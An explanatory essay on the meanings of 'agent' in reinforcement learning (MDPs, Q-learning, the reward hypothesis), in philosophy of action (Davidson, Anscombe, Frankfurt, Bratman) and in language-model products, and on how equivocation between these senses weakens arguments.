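# Three meanings of "agent" in reinforcement learning, philosophy and AI products

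## How one word came to have three technical uses

"A program that looks up its tic-tac-toe moves in a table, and adjusts the table after each win or loss, is an agent." In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, that sentence is true. In philosophy it is doubtful, since looking up a square in a table does not obviously amount to doing something for a reason. People who write about AI use the word in three ways:

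- In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever selects the actions, however it does so (an RL agent).
- In philosophy and in arguments about AI risk, an agent is a being or system that pursues goals of its own.
- In the software industry, an agent is a product in which a language model repeatedly chooses and calls tools, such as a web search or a file editor, until a task is done (an LLM agent).

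Philosophers and writers on AI risk mean slightly different things when they say an agent has goals of its own. Philosophers usually mean an intentional agent, a being that can act intentionally and for reasons. Writers on AI risk mean a goal-pursuer, a system that plans and acts across many situations to bring about the outcomes it is directed at.

All three uses grew out of everyday senses of the word, and several of the people who brought it into computing were fairly open about stretching its meaning.

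### Acting, and acting for someone else

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions of "agent" that researchers and companies were then using and traced them to two common meanings: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. The second meaning includes the first, since an estate agent who sells a house for its owner is also acting.

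Philosophy built on the plain meaning of "agent", one who acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. It says philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly, for the capacity to perform intentional actions, and traces this view to Aristotle and Hume. The entry also describes a much looser sense in which agency is "virtually everywhere", because anything that causes a change in something else acts on it. Chemists use "agent" in this sense when they call a solvent an agent.

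An early use of "agent" in computing came from Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger (1973). In *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence*, they proposed building AI programs out of a single kind of object, the actor, which works by exchanging messages with other actors. They described an actor as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". This was a metaphor, applied so broadly that numbers, functions and databases all counted as actors. Every actor also had an "intention", but this meant a check on the prerequisites and context of a message, and did not imply that a number in such a program intends anything.

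The idea of acting for someone else arrived with imagined products. *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)* (Willison, 2024) describes a film that Apple's chief executive John Sculley commissioned for a conference speech. The film showed a tablet-style computer with an agent called Phil. In the concept behind it, such agents did research and managed calendars for their owners. Companies kept this meaning in the 1990s. IBM's definition, one of the ten that Franklin and Graesser compared, described software that carries out operations on behalf of a user, with some independence and some knowledge of the user's goals. By contrast, another of the ten, from researchers at Apple, described agents as having "their own agendas".

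In *Software Agents*, a survey from BT Laboratories, Nwana (1996) complained that overuse of the word "agent" hid how varied the research under it was. Nwana still traced the concept back to Hewitt's actors, which were self-contained and ran concurrently.

### The definitions of 1995

The best-known definition of an agent in AI comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A robot's sensors might be cameras and its effectors motors. A software agent's inputs and actions are both strings of bits.

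The phrase "can view as" is important here. Russell and Norvig say explicitly that they mean the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A clock can count as a degenerate agent, since it perceives nothing but still moves its hands correctly. The square-root function on a calculator can also count as an agent, since it perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number.

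In this account, an agent's goals come from an observer, who picks a performance measure, such as the amount of dirt a vacuum cleaner collects in an eight-hour shift, and judges the agent by it. Russell and Norvig add in a footnote that the agent need not represent its goals internally. The calculator is very accurate, but nothing in its short program states that it will be judged on accuracy. So a system can be an excellent agent in the textbook sense without having goals in any sense that would interest a philosopher.

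The 1995 textbook's definition of an agent is broader than some retellings suggest. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) aims to clear up confusion about the word, but it wrongly credits the textbook with defining agents by a list of characteristics that includes adapting to change and creating and pursuing goals. The chapter's definition requires neither of these, so it can cover even an ordinary clock.

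Franklin and Graesser objected that Russell and Norvig's definition is too broad, because every program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Under their stricter definition, an agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. This excludes a payroll program, which runs once and then waits for someone to call it again, and whose output does not normally change its later input. Although "its own agenda" may suggest a being with purposes, Franklin and Graesser allowed the agenda to consist of goals that a designer built in, so a thermostat still qualifies, as they admitted.

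Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, took a different approach and separated two notions. Their weak notion, which they thought fairly uncontentious, covers a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language;
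- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- pro-activeness: it shows goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative, as well as responding.

Even the terms within this definition vary in meaning between authors. Autonomy here means running without human control. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its behaviour is determined by its own experience rather than by knowledge its designer built in. A program that runs unattended overnight on fixed rules is highly autonomous in the first sense but barely autonomous in the second.

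The stronger notion adds that people either conceptualise or implement the system using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. This covers a program that an engineer built with a data structure that works as a belief, as well as one that an engineer merely finds it convenient to describe as having beliefs.

Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which even a light switch can be coherently described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description fits everything the switch does but adds nothing, because we understand the switch well enough to explain it more simply. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires talk of beliefs and desires. But people need such talk less as they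 come to understand a machine better, so a system might stop being an agent when somebody works out its mechanism. Wooldridge and Jennings do argue that such talk will remain useful for very complex systems, since a full technical description of a computer is an impractical way to explain why a menu opens.

Two decades after the actor paper, Hewitt remarked at a workshop that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses researchers on agent-based computing just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings thought the lack of an agreed definition need not matter while people were building useful things, but they worried that without discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to misuse and confusing to researchers.

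### From textbooks to language-model products

Reinforcement learning researchers widely adopted the word, and their agent is much like Russell and Norvig's. It receives observations and selects actions, and its score comes from outside. When developers began to connect language models to tools in the early 2020s, they used the same word, but in the old sense of a helper who acts for someone. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* now gives both meanings in one entry. It first defines an agent as software that can reason about a user's inputs to plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf, and then as the entity in reinforcement learning that uses a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to maximise expected return.

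Researchers also use "agent" in different senses. Bent describes two papers about agents from the same AI conference. One connected several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. The other used reinforcement learning to train agents that play hide and seek and look for treasure in a simulated environment.

Some writers have tried to keep the philosophical meaning separate from the engineering one. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the concept from Aristotle and Hume through the software of the 1990s to language models, and states that an AI agent is not equivalent to a philosophical agent. But it also calls the AI agent a "concretization" of the philosophical concept, which suggests that the AI agent inherits something from it. An argument would have to show what, if anything, it inherits.

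### What a language model is, and how training produces one

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Xi and colleagues describe it, in the rigorous sense, as a conditional probability model. To produce a reply, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which are set during training.

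The first stage, pretraining, uses a huge collection of existing text. At each position, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and a training program computes a penalty, −log *p*. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection.

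A pretrained model is good at continuing documents, but its continuations aren't always helpful. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may add four more questions, because some documents, such as exam papers, are lists of questions. Developers therefore train the model further. They usually show it examples of good replies and adjust it to imitate them. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete attempt and a person, another model or an automatic check (such as whether computer code passes its tests) scores it. The training program then changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This training grades the model's own output, whereas pretraining grades its predictions of text that somebody else wrote.

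A trained model is distinct from the process that trained it. Training repeatedly runs the model, computes a score and changes the parameters. The trained model is the resulting set of numbers, together with the code that uses them. Training is designed to lower a penalty or raise a score, but the finished model does not necessarily represent that score or aim at it. Russell and Norvig's calculator is a simple example of something that performs well without representing a measure of its performance. Whether the same is true of a large language model depends on the model itself and cannot be determined from its training score.

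Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks by reinforcement learning. The model selects the actions during training, so it is an RL agent. The developer then puts it inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results to it, and sells the combination as an LLM agent. The developer can use both labels correctly without knowing whether the system acts for reasons or pursues outcomes across many situations.

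### Equivocation and the substitution test

Logicians call it equivocation when a key word changes meaning between the premises of an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. Here is an everyday case:

1. This suitcase is light.
2. Nothing light is dark.
3. So this suitcase is not dark.

Each premise is true on its natural reading, but "light" has a different meaning in each. The first premise means that the suitcase weighs little, and the second means that nothing pale is dark. These two facts are unrelated, so they don't support the conclusion.

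The same substitution can be applied to "agent" in this argument: the company's new product is an agent; agents act for reasons; so the product acts for reasons. With definitions in place of the word, the first premise becomes "the product is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses and calls tools until a task is done". The second becomes "beings that can act intentionally and for reasons act for reasons", which is true but doesn't connect to the first. The argument needs a further premise, that a system which calls tools in this way can act intentionally and for reasons, and anyone making the argument has to defend that premise.

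An author could reply that they meant "intentional agent" all along. That removes the equivocation and makes the argument valid, but the first premise then claims much more than the product's marketing can establish. Readers can test the argument with a single definition throughout as well as with the definition that suits each premise best. The argument has a gap if the definition changes between premises, and otherwise it has a premise that needs evidence of its own.

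The conclusion may still be true. The suitcase may well be cream-coloured, and anyone can check by looking. Similarly, experiments on how a system behaves in unfamiliar situations, or studies of what happens inside it, could give grounds for thinking that it pursues goals, whatever its makers call it.

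## The agent in reinforcement learning

The agent in a reinforcement learning (RL) problem is whatever selects the actions, so the word's meaning depends on what counts as an RL problem. Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of a situation in which each choice affects both the next score and the next situation. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's RL textbook, is a standard account.

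### A corridor with two rooms

Take a corridor with a room A, then a room B, then an exit. At each step a program moves left or right. Right from A leads to B, and right from B leads out. Left from B leads back to A, and left from A runs into a wall, so the program stays in A. Leaving B by the exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. This small problem has all the parts of an MDP:

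- a set of states, the situations the program can be in (A, B and the exit, where the run ends);
- a set of actions (left and right);
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s (here always 0 or 1, for example p(B | A, right) = 1);
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s (here r(B, right) = 1, and 0 otherwise);
- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay (here 0.9).

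"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how we describe the state. If the exit door jammed after three failed attempts, "B" would be an incomplete state, and we would have to add the number of attempts to it.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the total reward from some time t onwards, with later rewards discounted:

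Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return for a program that starts in that state and follows the policy from then on. It equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

Suppose the program always goes right. From B it collects 1 immediately, so V(B) = 1. From A it collects 0 and then moves to B, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the program instead tosses a fair coin at every step, the values fall to about 0.79 in B and 0.65 in A, because steps left delay the reward. A single step left from either room, followed by only steps right, reduces the return to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state, so always going right is optimal.

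This optimal RL agent fits entirely in a table with two lines, "A: right" and "B: right". The table has no entry for the exit and doesn't include the reward of 1 or the discount of 0.9. We needed those numbers to show that the table is optimal, but a program can follow the table without them.

If we set every reward to zero, every policy has value 0 in every room, so all policies are optimal, including the one in the table. The program behaves exactly as before, although there is no longer anything for it to achieve.

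Zero reward is a special case because it makes any behaviour optimal, but other rewards single out the same table. If the program loses 1 for every step it takes before getting out, going right is again the only optimal policy, with V(B) = −1 and V(A) = −1.9. The same is true if it earns 1 for every move right and loses 1 for every move left, wherever it is. Someone who watched the program walk out a thousand times couldn't tell whether the reward depended on leaving, on the number of steps or on the direction of each move.

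*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, contains a general recipe of this kind. Take any deterministic policy that looks only at the current state, and pay +1 whenever the program does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does anything else. In the corridor, this makes even "A: left, B: left" optimal, and the program walks into the wall forever. (The recipe suits tasks that never end. Where a run can end, a program paid +1 per step may gain by dragging it out, and paying 0 for a match and −1 for a miss avoids this.)

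So we can't tell from behaviour in a fixed set of situations what goal the agent has, or whether it has one. We would learn more from its behaviour in new situations. For example, if someone moved the exit to the far side of A, the table would still send the program right, into what is now a wall.

### The policy, the learner and the running system

Reinforcement learning researchers use "agent" for at least three different things: the policy, the algorithm that learns it, and the complete system in operation.

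OpenAI's teaching text *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* notes that people often swap the words "agent" and "policy" because the policy is in effect the agent's brain. Its example is "The policy is trying to maximize reward." It's hard to see what trying would consist of for a policy like our two-line table.

Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory article, keeps the two apart. The policy is the rule the agent uses to select actions, and the agent adjusts that rule as it gains experience. On this usage the agent is the learner. One well-known learning algorithm, Q-learning, stores a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The number estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm changes the estimate as follows:

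Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The part in square brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward just received with the highest estimate for the next state. The step size α determines how much of this difference the algorithm adds to the old estimate.

Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 0 and α is 0.5. On its first run the program wanders until it leaves through B, and Q(B, right) rises to 0.5. No other estimate changes, because every other move earned no reward and led to a state with estimates of 0. On the second run the program goes straight out. Q(A, right) becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, and Q(B, right) rises to 0.75. If the program keeps trying both actions in both rooms, these two estimates approach 0.9 and 1, the values we calculated earlier.

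In Q-learning, the reward enters the agent and changes its stored estimates. But once the estimates settle, a programmer can copy the better action for each room into a two-line table and delete the estimates. If the exit then stopped giving a reward, the table would still select the same actions. In a program still running Q-learning, the estimates would fall towards zero, and the program would gradually lose its preference for the exit.

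"Agent" can also mean the complete running system. *Agents and Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, defines an agent as a body together with a controller, and its examples include a dog, a lamp and a corporation. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans in an office, using sensors, an arm, navigation software and a battery. The whole robot would be an agent under the first definition, but Sutton and Barto reserve the word for the part that decides whether to search, wait for someone to bring a can, or go and recharge. That part receives a reward of 1 for each can and -3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

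These differences change what ordinary sentences mean. "The agent maximises reward" is true of our table in the sense that no policy has a higher expected return. If the agent is Q-learning, the sentence means that the updates tend to lead to policies with higher returns. If the agent is the can-collecting robot, it may just mean that the robot picks up a lot of cans. Similarly, "the agent learns" is true of Q-learning but not of the finished table.

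Researchers' habits help to blur the difference. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that the field tends to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. This makes it natural to call the solution, a fixed policy, "the agent". They want researchers to also study learning as adaptation that never finishes, in which case it is more natural to call the learner the agent. They quote Sutton and Barto's textbook, which says that an agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". Whatever "trying" means here, the description fits an algorithm that is still updating much better than a table that has stopped changing.

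### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This usually puts the boundary between agent and environment well inside the body. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, because the agent can send a voltage to a motor but cannot simply decide where the arm will end up. If we describe a person this way, their muscles and skeleton are also part of the environment.

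The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, but its knowledge may extend further. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. An agent may also know exactly how its reward is computed, but Sutton and Barto always place that computation outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the same machine. They do so because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left.

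The rule is a little awkward if we take it literally. A program running Q-learning cannot rewrite its own update formula, yet nobody counts the formula as part of the program's environment. The rule works best as advice about where to draw the line between agent and environment once we have decided what the actions are.

There is usually more than one reasonable place to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. In Sutton and Barto's driving example, the actions might be movements of the steering wheel and pedals, the turning forces on the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles, or choices of where to drive, and each option puts the boundary in a different place. A complicated robot may contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of the situation another faces. What counts as the agent therefore depends partly on how we describe the problem.

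By convention, the reward is outside the agent, which matters for later arguments. When a textbook states that an RL agent's goal is to maximise reward, it is describing the problem someone has set. The statement would be just as true of our two-line table, whose "goal" is a number attached to a door.

### Why researchers say "agent"

Researchers in reinforcement learning could have used a word other than "agent". Psychologists speak of an organism that receives stimuli and makes responses. Control engineers, who study the same kind of problem as reinforcement learning researchers, speak of a controller that sends control signals to a "plant", the system under control. Sutton and Barto explain in a footnote that they prefer "agent", "environment" and "action" to the engineers' terms because these words mean something to a wider audience.

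Sutton (2022) defends the term "agent" more fully in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*. He wants vocabulary that psychologists, economists, engineers and AI researchers can share, and he says "organism" would make it hard to think of the decision-maker as a machine. He quotes a dictionary that defines an agent as a person or thing that takes an active role or produces a specified effect. He prefers "agent" even to "decision maker" because it "connotes autonomy and purposiveness".

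Sutton is more cautious about the agent's inputs, which he calls "observations" rather than "sensations" partly to avoid metaphysical discussions about whether a machine can have sensations. A reader could raise the same worry about purposes, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to "agent" on similar grounds. But Sutton thinks the word should convey purpose. For him, a decision-maker is essentially something that acts with some autonomy, is sensitive to its input and has a purposeful effect on its future input. Our table meets most of this description, since it acts without help, distinguishes A from B, and determines what it receives next by its choice in A. The corridor example doesn't settle whether that effect is purposeful.

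The mathematics doesn't settle it either. We can replace "agent" with "controller" throughout the definition of an MDP without changing any calculation or theorem. Facts about how a particular system works might settle it.

Sutton does propose a common model of those workings, with four components:

- perception, which summarises what has happened so far;
- a reactive policy, which turns the summary into an action;
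- a value function, which estimates future reward;
- a transition model, which predicts the results of possible actions and so allows planning.

He adds that few agents have all four fully developed. The two-line table has only the policy, while a program with all four could imagine several routes and compare them before moving. Both programs are RL agents, but the second is much closer to what philosophers and writers on AI risk mean by "agent".

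Abel and colleagues welcome this kind of work because they think the field neglects it. They write that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP or one of its close variants, but no clear standard model of an agent. Someone might suggest Q-learning, but it is only one of many procedures that could run inside an agent. They add that researchers struggle even to say precisely what separates "model-based" agents, which predict the results of their actions, from "model-free" ones.

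A basic theorem of reinforcement learning is that every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. A lookup table like ours is therefore always enough, in principle, for optimal behaviour in a finite MDP.

In practice it often isn't, which limits what we can conclude from the corridor. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, too many to list, so a learner has to use something more compact, such as a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are positions. Such a network can't store a separate move for each position, so it has to exploit patterns, and it may or may not come to represent things like goals or the likely results of moves. Sutton and Barto point out that TD-Gammon, a very strong backgammon program, may choose badly in positions that never come up in games against experts.

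### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, as Sutton and Barto state it, is that we can think of whatever we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If his definition and the hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

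In practice, researchers use the hypothesis as a working method. To make a robot walk, they have rewarded it in proportion to its forward motion. Sutton and Barto recommend that a chess program receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise learn to capture pieces but lose the game. A poor choice of discount can also cause problems. In one of their exercises, a maze robot receives +1 for escaping, with no discount, and shows no improvement. Its score is the same whether it escapes after ten steps or a million. Adding a reward of −1 for every step would make faster escapes score higher.

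*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what we mean by "goals and purposes". If a goal is just one particular deterministic policy that we want the program to follow, the hypothesis is true, because we can express that goal with a reward of +1 when the program's action matches the policy and −1 when it doesn't.

No reward that depends only on the current state and action can express certain goals. Suppose the goal is to take different actions in two states, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. For both acceptable policies to be optimal, each action has to be a best choice in each state. But then taking the same action in both states is also optimal, which violates the goal.

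Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Because chance plays a part, the preferences have to rank gambles over histories as well. In the notation below, A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ~ B means that they are equally good, and pA + (1−p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

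1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Being indifferent between an apple and a banana is fine, but having no view about how they compare is not.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
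4. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some probability p makes the gamble pA + (1−p)C exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Together they guarantee that there is a utility function u, which assigns each history a number so that preferred gambles have higher expected utility. The change in utility at each new step can already serve as a kind of reward, but it may depend on the entire history, and a program with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

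The fifth axiom removes that dependence. In symbols, with tA standing for "step t, then A" and γ for γ(t), it is

[1/(1+γ)] tA + [γ/(1+γ)] B ~ [1/(1+γ)] tB + [γ/(1+γ)] A

which in terms of utility amounts to u(tA) − u(tB) = γ[u(A) − u(B)]. Say that in the corridor we prefer leaving now to never leaving by 1 unit, and γ is 0.9 for every step. Then we must prefer "one more step, then leave" to "one more step, then never leave" by 0.9, whatever the extra step is. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the latest step, such that u(th) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and history h. This is the calculation that gave V(A) = 0.9.

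Some of people's goals violate these axioms. Abel and colleagues doubt the completeness axiom because values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable, and they see no obvious common scale for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Writing a reward function still requires ranking such things.

Goals with a side constraint can violate independence. For example, a delivery robot might have to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. Plan A earns 1 and uses exactly the budget, plan B earns 3 but goes one unit over, and plan C earns nothing and leaves one unit unused. The robot must choose A over B because B exceeds the budget. But a fair coin toss between B and C stays within budget on average and earns an average of 1.5, while a toss between A and C earns an average of only 0.5. Mixing A and B with C in the same proportion reverses the preference,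 which independence rules out. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and show that constraints can also violate continuity.

Attitudes to risk can also cause problems. In another of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variable totals enough, its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A policy without access to the earlier reward cannot do this, and the goal violates the fifth axiom. Adding the earlier reward to the state solves the problem. Abel and colleagues instead attribute the conflict with risk to the independence axiom, citing the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate that axiom.

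The axioms also matter for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* warns that the inferred reward may be inadequate unless the agent's preferences obey axioms like these.

Finally, the theorem does not specify whose preferences it concerns. Bowling and colleagues first prove it for an agent with its own preferences, then adapt it to a situation they describe as common in practice, where a designer has the preferences and a separate learner receives the reward. In this version, the axioms constrain only the designer's preferences. The learner can be anything that responds to the reward, and it may end up as a two-line table.

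## The agent in philosophy

Reinforcement learning researchers call something an agent because it selects the actions in a problem. Philosophers usually start with people, and ask how the things we do differ from the things that merely happen to us. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of his papers from 1963 onwards, Donald Davidson (2001) illustrates the difference with an ordinary morning. He counts getting up, shaving and going downstairs as things he did, and being woken by a violin and stumbling on the edge of a rug as things that happened to him.

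### One action under several descriptions

In Davidson's famous example, a person flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar that somebody is home. Davidson counts this as a single action with four descriptions. The person meant to turn on the light and didn't mean to alert anyone, although turning on the light and alerting the burglar were the same event. Whether the event was intentional therefore depends on which description we use.

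In 1971 Davidson argued that a person is the agent of an event if and only if they did it intentionally under some description. Someone who flips a light switch and unknowingly alerts a burglar is therefore the agent of the alerting, because the same event was also the intentional flipping of the switch.

The test also applies to spilling coffee. Someone who tips out a cup on purpose, knowing it holds coffee, spills the coffee intentionally. If they think it holds tea, they don't spill the coffee intentionally, but the spill is still their action because they meant to empty the cup. If somebody else bumps their hand, the spill isn't their action at all. Mistakes can also be actions. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose, but misreading is a way of reading, and the person meant to read the sign.

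The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already argued in *Intention* (1957) that one action can be intentional under some descriptions and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry credits the two of them with what it calls the standard conception of action, which makes two claims:

- Intentional action is more basic than action, so anything we do unintentionally depends on something we do intentionally.
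- There is a close connection between acting intentionally and acting for a reason.

On the standard conception, an agent is a being with the capacity to act intentionally. A thermostat that switches on a noisy boiler can cause a baby to wake, but waking the baby is the thermostat's action only if the thermostat did something intentionally, such as switching on the boiler. Some philosophers reject this conception and define agency as the power to start things, because they think an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention.

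Anscombe and Davidson both took their early account of acting for a reason from Aristotle. In this account, a reason combines a person's goal with their view of how to reach it. Davidson calls this combination a "primary reason", consisting of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude can be a sense of duty, a lasting value or a passing fancy, and the person needn't judge the action a good idea. Davidson writes that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never believe it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in.

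### The causal theory and the nervous climber

A person can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, Larry goes to the barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both there. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went only for the haircut. Davidson argued that we can explain the difference between the two reasons only by saying that the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go, and the desire for a soda didn't.

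On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. Someone can accept the standard conception and reject the standard theory. Anscombe's own work inspired the theory's main rival, which holds that people's behaviour is intentional because they have a special kind of knowledge of what they are doing.

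Other critics try to tell Larry's two reasons apart without appealing to causes, by asking what he would have done if one of them had been absent. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. Health is her reason if she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but wouldn't have eaten it if it weren't healthy. A causal theorist can agree, and say that these claims about what she would have done are true because of what caused her to eat. The critics reply that they are true because of the purpose of her action, and that we can't reduce purposes to causes. Most philosophers of action side with the causal theorists.

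Davidson at first thought that a belief and a desire were enough to explain an intentional action. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that they aren't, because a person can want to do something without having settled on doing it. Someone may want clean teeth, believe that this takes a trip to the dentist, and still not go until they form an intention to go. Davidson later accepted that we can't reduce intentions to beliefs and desires, and many versions of the theory now give intentions the central role.

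The phrase "in the right way" has caused the most trouble for the theory. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. They have caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't let go intentionally, and arguably he didn't act at all. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

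Causal theorists have tried several repairs. One is to require that an intention cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. Another is to require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was letting go on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, but a climber whose nerves loosened his grip would not adjust. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought it a mistake to look only at what comes before an action. In his view, a movement is an action when the person is guiding it as it happens. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out "the right way" completely.

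A machine could go wrong in the same way as the climber. A robot might store the goal of putting down a crate, and its planning program might work so hard that a circuit overheats and the gripper goes limp. The stored goal would have caused the crate to drop, but the robot would not have put it down. So to show that a machine is an agent under the standard theory, researchers would have to find states that represent its goals and show that those states guide what it does.

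### More demanding accounts

Frankfurt and Bratman both required more than intentional action, but they were trying to explain something different. In a 1971 article, Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents because they care about their own motives. A smoker may have a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire to be free of that desire. When someone wants to have a desire and wants it to move them to act, they "identify" with it. On this account, an animal that never takes a view of its own desires could still be an agent, but it wouldn't be a person.

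In 1992, David Velleman argued that Frankfurt had exposed a flaw in the standard theory. People can apparently disown any of the attitudes that move them, so an account in which attitudes cause movements seems to leave out the person. Velleman concluded that some attitude must fill the agent's role, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. A smoker who gives in to a craving they disown still takes part in the action, though in a defective way. Mele's reply works as a defence of the standard theory, which is meant only to explain intentional action, not its most refined human forms.

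Bratman agreed with Velleman that the standard theory doesn't explain how people govern themselves, but looked for the answer in plans. People commit themselves to courses of action that stretch over months or years. Some of their commitments are policies about their own motives, such as a policy of never treating anger as a reason to send an email. Bratman argues that these self-governing policies can "speak for the agent" because they help to make someone the same agent over time and specify which desires count as reasons when that person deliberates.

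O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, looks for a boundary between an insect and a person. A bee that senses nectar behind a barrier might keep flying at the barrier, whatever evidence it gets that it can't get through. O'Brien suggests that an intentional agent needs more flexibility than this. It has to revise its information rationally and be able to set aside desires when the situation makes them hopeless. It also needs some independence from the desires that its biology or its designer gave it.

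Randomness wouldn't supply that independence. O'Brien imagines a computer that, in a certain state, has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20% chance of acting on it. The designer no longer determines what the computer does, but it still isn't clear that the computer itself controls anything.

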